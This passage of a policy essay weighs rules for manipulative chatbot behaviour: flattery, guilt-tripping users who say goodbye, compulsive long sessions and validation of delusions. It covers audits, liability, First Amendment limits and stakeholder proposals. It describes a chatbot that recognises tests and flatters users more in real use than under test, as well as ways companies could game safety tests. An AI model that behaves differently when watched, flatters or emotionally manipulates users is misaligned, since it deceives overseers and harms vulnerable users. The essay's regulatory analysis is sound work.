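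The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't determine how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests the bonus mattered. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them. The researchers tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

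A regulator could use much the same system for chatbots. It would assign the auditors, pay them from a fund that all companies contribute to, and have someone else regrade a random fifth of the conversations. This would go further than California's audits, which mainly check whether a company followed its own policies.

The accuracy bonus would be harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineers measured pollution with the same technology, but people's and models' ratings of flattery often differ. If auditors earned more for matching one other grader, they might learn to copy that grader's mistakes. The regulator would do better to compare the auditors' grades with the combined judgment of several people.

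### Incident reports, outside research and penalties

Incident reports can reveal failures that are too rare to show up in a test sample or that nobody thought to test. OpenAI acknowledges that a test of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily, and an affected user might report one. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2026 version of California's SB 1119 would have required companies to let third parties report risks to children and see other people's reports.

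Regulators can't calculate a rate from such reports, because they don't know how many people had the same experience and didn't report it. People who enjoy flattery, for example, are unlikely to report it.

Outside researchers can run experiments that a company would rather avoid. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) points out that platforms control which experiments happen, and that lawsuits and the need for revenue limit what they are willing to test. So the researchers built a browser extension that reordered volunteers' social media feeds as they browsed, without the platform's permission. A similar extension could remove flattery from a chatbot's replies for half the volunteers in a study. But it would not work in a phone app, and the volunteers might differ from other users.

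A penalty for the gap between tested and ordinary behavior would apply whether the company planned the gap or the model learned it in training. The Digital Fairness Act's ban on undermining compliance might cover some of these cases. In the earlier example, the chatbot that recognized tests flattered users in 3.4% of test replies and 7.1% of real ones. With a perfect grader and 1,000 replies of each kind, the margin of error on that 3.7-percentage-point gap would be about 2 points. The regulator could therefore be confident that the gap was real, though a gap of half a point could easily be chance.

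A gap doesn't prove that anyone cheated. OpenAI's forecast for the calculator trick was too low by a factor of 21 because its simulation was imperfect. A law could therefore allow some difference, as Europe's road tests for cars do, and reserve the largest penalties for companies that knew about a gap and kept selling the product. The law would also have to require companies to look for gaps, because otherwise they could avoid those penalties by never measuring. Lower penalties for companies that report their own gaps would give them a reason to look carefully.

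### What the remedies cost

The most serious drawback is the loss of privacy. A sample of 3,000 conversations with teenagers might include messages about abuse, illness or sex that the teenagers have shown to nobody else. OpenAI's software removed names and other identifying details before its tests, but someone who describes a rare disease and a small town may still be recognizable.

Privacy protections can also make inspection harder. The June version of SB 1119 would have required companies to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot retain them. An inspector who arrived a week later would have found few to sample. A company could grade the conversations before deleting them and keep only the totals, but then nobody could check the grades.

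Grading errors make the privacy problem worse. With the error rates in the earlier example, a grader would flag about 150 of the 3,000 conversations, and people would have to read all the flagged ones to find about three real violations.

Regulators also depend on companies to supply the conversations. A company could leave out the worst ones, and Marino and Lane note that verifying information without direct access to its source remains an open problem. A regulator could partly check for omissions by talking to the chatbot through ordinary accounts and later looking for those conversations in the company's records. If the ones in which the chatbot flattered the user were missing, the rest of the records would be suspect.

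Some harms, such as a teenager's gradual loss of contact with her friends, don't appear in any single conversation. To detect this from chat records, an inspector would have to read months of her conversations, which is far more intrusive than reading one conversation from each of many users. Researchers using a long-term comparison group could instead ask teenagers about their friendships, without reading anything they wrote to the chatbot.

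## Which kind of rule suits which behavior?

The choice depends mainly on whether regulators can measure the result they want and whether one remedy would work for most products. Coglianese and Lazer suggest an outcome standard where the result is easy to measure. Where it is hard to measure, they suggest a design mandate if companies are similar enough to use the same remedy, and a management-based rule if they are not. Manipulative behaviors differ on both points. For example, pleading with a user who says goodbye is easy to recognize and stop, but validating a delusion is hard to recognize and hard to stop.

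### What each type of rule does well

The main argument for outcome standards is that they make compliance cheaper. Montgomery and colleagues explain that a company usually knows more than a regulator about its own product, so it can find the cheapest way to reach a given result. Under an outcome standard, a company that trains its own model might reduce flattery by changing the reward used in training, while a startup that rents a model and may be unable to retrain it can rewrite the chatbot's instructions instead.

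An outcome standard also leaves room for better methods. A law requiring cars to have lights would rule out relying on an infrared system, even if that system let drivers see in the dark more cheaply. A design mandate can also miss causes found later. A ban on training with thumbs-up clicks, written just after the GPT-4o episode, would not have covered the grader instructions and user profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues later linked to inappropriate agreement. Since 1993, a presidential order has directed federal agencies to specify results instead of methods where feasible.

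Montgomery and colleagues add that an outcome standard is harder to write in a particular company's favor than a design mandate. That protection is limited, because a company can also lobby over which products a law covers. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

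Coglianese, in his essay for The Regulatory Review, calls the superiority of outcome standards largely theoretical. He warns that they are especially likely to fail if regulators can't monitor compliance well, or if the goal leaves out something society cares about. The diesel cases illustrate the monitoring problem. Airbags illustrate the incomplete goal, because American regulators first tested them with dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that passed created additional risks for children and smaller adults. A flattery test based on conversations with healthy adults could similarly miss risks to other people.

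Outcome standards can also be complicated and contested. Both businesses and environmental groups have sued EPA over its emission limits. The agency has also added so many requirements to its nitrogen oxide tests that engine makers now employ teams of engineers to follow them, which a startup with six employees could not do.

A design mandate works better when legislators already know an effective remedy and would struggle to measure its results. But the law may keep requiring that remedy after better ones appear, or may require one that never worked.

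Management-based rules suit varied products and poorly understood problems. A homework tutor, a general assistant and a romantic companion can all flatter people, but the same amount of praise may be harmless in one and risky in another. American food regulators face similar variety among meat plants. They require each plant to identify the steps where contamination could occur, decide how to control it and keep records.

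The usual objection is that a company can do the paperwork and change nothing. It could list flattery as a medium risk, add a line about honesty to the chatbot's instructions, and file the assessment. A better rule would require the company to predict how much each measure will reduce flattery, run a test that the regulator chose, and publish the prediction and the result. If the company predicted that flattery would fall from 20% to 10% and it only fell to 19%, the company would have to try something else. The regulator would not need to know the right level of flattery in advance.

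### Who pays for rare errors

Legislators also have to decide whether a company is liable when its chatbot misbehaves despite reasonable care. Under strict liability it is, but under a duty to take reasonable measures it is liable only if it took too little care. California chose a duty to take reasonable measures for its list of unwanted behaviors. New York came closer to strict liability, since the signed text from the New York State Senate contains no defense for a company that took reasonable care over its chatbot's replies.

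Suppose a companion app would seriously harm 100 users a year without safeguards, at an average loss of $100,000 each. Safeguards costing $2 million a year would prevent 90 of these cases, avoiding $9 million in losses. Spending another $3 million would prevent five more, avoiding only $500,000 in losses. A court that weighed costs against benefits would require only the $2 million safeguards. A company that had to pay for all the harm would also choose only those, because paying for the five additional cases would cost less than preventing them.

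In this example, the company takes the same care under either standard, but the remaining $1 million in losses falls on the ten victims under reasonable measures and on the company under strict liability. Under strict liability, courts also don't have to decide which precautions were reasonable for a new technology, and a company benefits from finding safeguards that no court would have known to require.

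These advantages depend on the company paying roughly what the harm costs. New York's penalty of up to $25,000 per violation could apply whether a chatbot encouraged self-harm or overpraised a poem. A fine of that size for harmless praise would push companies to make their chatbots cold or exclude minors. The attorney general can reserve the largest fines for serious cases, but companies would have to trust the office to do so.

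The Business Council objected that an earlier version of the bill gave a company acting in good faith no chance to fix an accidental violation before facing penalties. The signed law doesn't provide one either. A short period to fix violations would be sensible for excessive compliments, but not for encouragement of suicide.

Small firms have particular trouble with rare, expensive errors. A startup with one-hundredth of the app's users and the same safeguards would expect one serious case every ten years. Liability for one death could bankrupt it, while a large company can treat such cases as a predictable cost. Insurance could spread the risk if insurers learned to estimate it.

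But a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of a large judgment may not deter a startup with little money. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company accused of contributing to several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

A duty to take reasonable measures may also protect a startup's users less. The safeguards would prevent about $90,000 in losses at the startup, so a court might not require them if they still cost $2 million a year. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing a list of cheaper measures that small firms must adopt.

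### What American courts may allow

The First Amendment restricts laws that limit speech, and a chatbot mostly produces sentences. Courts are wary of laws that depend on what someone says, and even more wary of laws that allow one opinion on a subject but not another. Such laws usually face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling purpose and limits no more speech than necessary.

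In March 2026, the Supreme Court applied this principle to professional advice. *Chiles v. Salazar* concerned Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for young people, which is treatment intended to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. SCOTUSblog reports that the Court ruled 8 to 1 for a licensed counselor who offered only talk therapy. The Court found that the ban discriminated against her views, told the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

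New York calls flattery the product of a "design feature", but that label may not help the state much in court. In the Supreme Court case over a conversion therapy ban, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a counselor's speech "does not become conduct just because the State may call it that," according to CAFE's *Case Brief SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*.

A company could argue that a flattery ban also favors one opinion, because it lets a chatbot call a child's essay weak but not wonderful. New York could answer that the ban covers every subject and takes no side in any public debate. That answer might matter to Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor, who joined the majority in *Chiles*. They wrote separately that a more neutral law might present a harder question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026).

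It is also unclear whether a chatbot's replies deserve the same protection as a counselor's. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. The company and Google settled in January 2026. In a related dispute, Elon Musk's xAI sued in July to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that digitally undress people. In *strict scrutiny*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis condemn the tools but consider the ban far too broad.

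States have more freedom to punish deception. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar* lists fraud among the few exceptions the Court has recognized. If a chatbot tells a paying customer that it will suffer when she logs off, a state can call this a false statement made to keep her business. Praise for an essay is an opinion, which is much harder to prove false. According to the Associated Press, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under ordinary consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

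#### Vague words

A law can also be unconstitutional if it is so vague that people can't tell what it forbids. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, made a similar complaint about New York's bill, arguing that companies could not objectively determine whether a reply simulated companionship or put flattery ahead of the user's safety. It also warned that the ban on encouraging a child to "self-isolate" could cover basic public health warnings. On that reading, a chatbot might break the law by telling a child with measles to stay home.

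The New York State Senate's first version of the bill, from January 2026, prohibited only flattery that took priority over safety. The signed law dropped that condition. A grader no longer has to weigh flattery against safety, but the ban appears to cover harmless compliments too.

Making the law more precise could create a different constitutional problem. Companies would know exactly what to avoid under a ban on praising users for stopping medication, but such a ban singles out one message. A ban on all flattery is more neutral but vaguer. New York's attorney general could reduce the vagueness by publishing examples of allowed and prohibited replies.

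#### Timers, notices and age checks

*What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* (Sofi, 2026) notes that a timer, such as China's proposed two-hour reminder, has the advantage of working without anyone reading the conversation. A rule that turns off push notifications by default can likewise apply whatever the notifications say. By contrast, a rule that made chatbots stop responding with empathy to distressed users could be challenged as viewpoint discrimination.

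Still, courts may reject neutral limits. On February 27, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day on social media for users under 16. The judge thought NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, was likely to win its First Amendment challenge (Kalau, 2026). The ruling is preliminary and concerns social media, but companies could use a similar argument against California's default limits on chatbots.

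Required notices are open to legal challenge because they make a company deliver the government's message. NetChoice sued New York on November 13, 2026, over state-written warnings on websites, according to *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026). Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group* reports that NetChoice is also fighting mental health warnings in Minnesota. A short notice that a chatbot is an AI should be easier to defend, since nobody disputes that it is true.

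New York's law also depends on age checks, and courts have recently disagreed about laws that restrict minors' access to social media. In June 2026, a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age verification and parental consent rules for social media. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) notes that the judge left in place a required dashboard where parents can monitor a child's messages. That same month, a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio in a case over its law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, another collection of posts, Masnick and Gellis blame that decision on a moral panic.

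Companies may find it hard to defeat a whole law quickly. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) describes a judge who found the law impossible to obey but still sent the case to trial because of an earlier Supreme Court ruling. Under New York's law, if a court strikes down one part, the rest remains in force, so the limit on memory could survive even if a court struck down the flattery ban.

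State laws face federal opposition too. Sofi notes that a December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge certain state AI laws and to put conditions on states' funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court.

### What advocates and industry want

The groups lobbying over these laws disagree mostly about who should have to act while the evidence is incomplete. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez sponsored New York's law and worked on it with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media. She argues in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* that waiting leaves more children open to exploitation.

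Common Sense Media's *Advanced AI Chatbots* explains why the bill covers more than companion apps. A child may start by asking a general chatbot for homework help, move on to personal problems, and then treat its replies as advice from a trusted friend. General chatbots can therefore cause the same kinds of harm as companion apps.

The Business Council shares the goal of protecting children but thinks the bill would ban ordinary teaching. Its example is a tutor saying "I think you did a great job on that answer", which might count as a personal opinion. It wanted a narrower definition of chatbots, an exemption for educational tools, and time to see how the state's 2025 law worked. Legislators accepted some of its criticisms. They dropped a ban on chatbots using words such as "I" and "me" and left enforcement to the attorney general instead of also letting users sue.

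ITIF also sees a need for rules after recent suicides and violence. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), it recommends parental controls, clear definitions and a setting on a child's device that signals to apps that the user is underage. It advises against regulating time limits or making sycophancy a scapegoat. Parents could still set their own limits, which allows for differences between families but helps less when parents don't know what their child is using.

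Data & Society, a research institute, would protect adults as well. In its interviews, people generally knew they were talking to a machine and still found comfort in its constant affirmation. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) therefore recommends limits on chatbot design, independent audits and incident reports, and it would treat sycophancy that reinforces harmful beliefs as a safety failure. It still recommends regular reminders, but these would explain the chatbot's limitations and the signs of dependence.

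Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, prefers a federal duty of care that would require companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test their chatbots and publish the results. The group's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that voluntary promises are too easy to abandon, and notes that large AI companies kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

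The most far-reaching proposal is in Bernstein's (2026) policy brief for the Brookings Institution, *From Bans to Recalls*. It would require companies to prove that a companion chatbot is safe before releasing it, as drug makers must, and would let regulators recall chatbots already on the market. Bernstein regards bans on companion chatbots for minors as a kind of recall, because companies could redesign the product and bring it back. The strongest reason for such a rule is that, without it, a company that makes a safer but less engaging chatbot may lose users to one that doesn't.

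Requiring proof of safety would make companies, rather than users, bear the consequences of uncertainty. But even a large trial could not prove that a chatbot was free of harms that are very rare or slow to develop. Regulators would have to accept weaker evidence or keep many useful products off the market.

### Applying the criteria to four behaviors

| Behavior | Rule that fits best | What to measure | A likely way to game it |
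|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Management-based rule with a required test | How much more often the chatbot praises good work than bad | Agreeing with users without praising them |
| Guilt at goodbye | Ban on the tactic | Messages around a goodbye | Moving the plea to an earlier message or a notification |
| Compulsive long sessions | Adjustable limits for children, plus trials at large companies | How much longer people stay than they intended | Spreading use across sessions or apps |
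| Validation of delusions | Management-based rule with liability for careless harm | Whether the chatbot reinforces a delusion in long test conversations | Giving a hotline number, then agreeing again |

#### Flattery

Because flattery has no single remedy and the right amount of praise varies by product, a management-based rule is the best starting point. It should impose a duty to take reasonable measures, rather than strict liability. ITIF's warning about scapegoating is a reason not to blame flattery for every harm, but Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that unwarranted affirmation affects how people treat others.

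The required test could use strong and weak essays. Suppose a chatbot calls 90% of the strong essays excellent and 70% of the weak ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the company only makes the chatbot colder, the rates might fall to 30% and 10%, leaving the gap unchanged. To widen the gap, the chatbot has to distinguish better between good and bad work. Publishing both rates and the gap would let parents and regulators see both flattery and coldness.

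A company could train the chatbot on essays like those in the test, or teach it to endorse bad ideas in a neutral tone. Regulators would therefore need new material for each round and a separate test of whether the chatbot agrees with mistaken claims. After several rounds of published results, they would know better what companies can achieve and could set a numerical limit. They could set a strict limit on praise for plainly dangerous decisions sooner, because graders have less doubt that such praise is unwarranted.

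#### Guilt at goodbye

A ban suits chatbot replies that pressure users not to leave, because the remedy is known and companies can apply it to almost any product. Bernstein quotes a chatbot that tells a departing user, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don’t leave, I need you!" A company can easily find such replies before release by saying goodbye to its own chatbot, so it is fair to make the company bear the risk of any it misses.

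A regulator could test a chatbot by sending it 200 goodbyes in varied wording and allowing one manipulative reply. A chatbot that replied manipulatively to one goodbye in 1,000 would fail only about 2% of the time, while one that did so for 5% of goodbyes would almost never pass. Allowing one such reply protects a careful company from failing over an isolated error while still detecting regular manipulation.

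A company could evade the test by moving the plea to just before the user leaves, or by sending a notification an hour later saying that the chatbot feels lonely. Testers should therefore also read the preceding messages and leave the account open for a day or two.

The legal argument is strongest against false claims of need or suffering and weaker against hints such as "Before you go, I have something to show you", which may be true. A ban limited to deception would therefore miss the tactic that kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

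#### Compulsive long sessions

A default limit that parents can change is simple and cheap to implement, but the evidence from games gives little assurance that it would make children better off, so it should be provisional. Large companies could be responsible for comparing it with alternatives, such as the "time-based downshifts" that Data & Society recommends, which make the interaction less intense as time passes. If China adopts its proposed two-hour reminder, researchers could study that remedy on a large scale too. Sofi cites an estimate that AI social apps there had 70.3 million active users in November 2025.

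Average session length is a poor measure of success. Suppose people spend an hour per session on each of two apps, but had planned to spend 55 minutes on one and 20 on the other. The second app keeps them 40 minutes longer than they intended. Researchers could ask a random sample of users at the start of a session how long they plan to stay, then compare the answers with how long they actually stay. Because being asked might make people leave sooner, researchers would also need a comparison group that is not asked.

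A company could make its results look better by asking users how long they plan to stay just after an enticing message, when they are likely to plan a longer stay. It could also encourage several short sessions instead of one long one, or move users to another app it owns. Regulators should specify when companies ask the question, and should count each person's daily use across all of a company's products.

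#### Validation of delusions

This behavior is dangerous but rare, and the best response may depend on the person. Sofi points out that clinicians handling a crisis give firm directions and challenge distorted thinking, while chatbots tend to validate it. But nobody has shown that a chatbot should contradict every delusional statement, and blunt disagreement might drive a frightened person away. A management-based rule could require companies to develop safeguards with clinicians, give users a way to reach human help, and report serious incidents.

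A flat ban would be hard to write because the state would have to define which beliefs are delusions. A user who says that God speaks to her may be describing her faith. A duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable injury would avoid some of this difficulty and let victims seek compensation when a company ignored a known danger.

Testers could run conversations in which a simulated user develops a delusion over dozens of messages, then measure how often the chatbot strengthens it. Data & Society also proposes that companies report missed crises, false alarms and how long it took to connect people with help. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026, partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers to help in conversations about impaired reality. Americans for Responsible Innovation says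 a required risk assessment would probably have caught this problem. That is plausible only if the assessment included such conversations, but California lets companies choose their own evaluations.

The easiest way for a company to game the test would be to give a hotline number whenever certain words appear, then go back to agreeing with the user. It could also end any conversation that sounded strange, which would improve its score but might leave someone alone in a crisis. The test should therefore continue after the hotline message and count abrupt endings separately.

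Bernstein's proposed recall power would be most useful here, because no test will catch every case. She notes that most recalls in other industries are voluntary and the power to order one gives companies a reason to test more carefully. A chatbot recall could be much faster than a car recall, since OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o.
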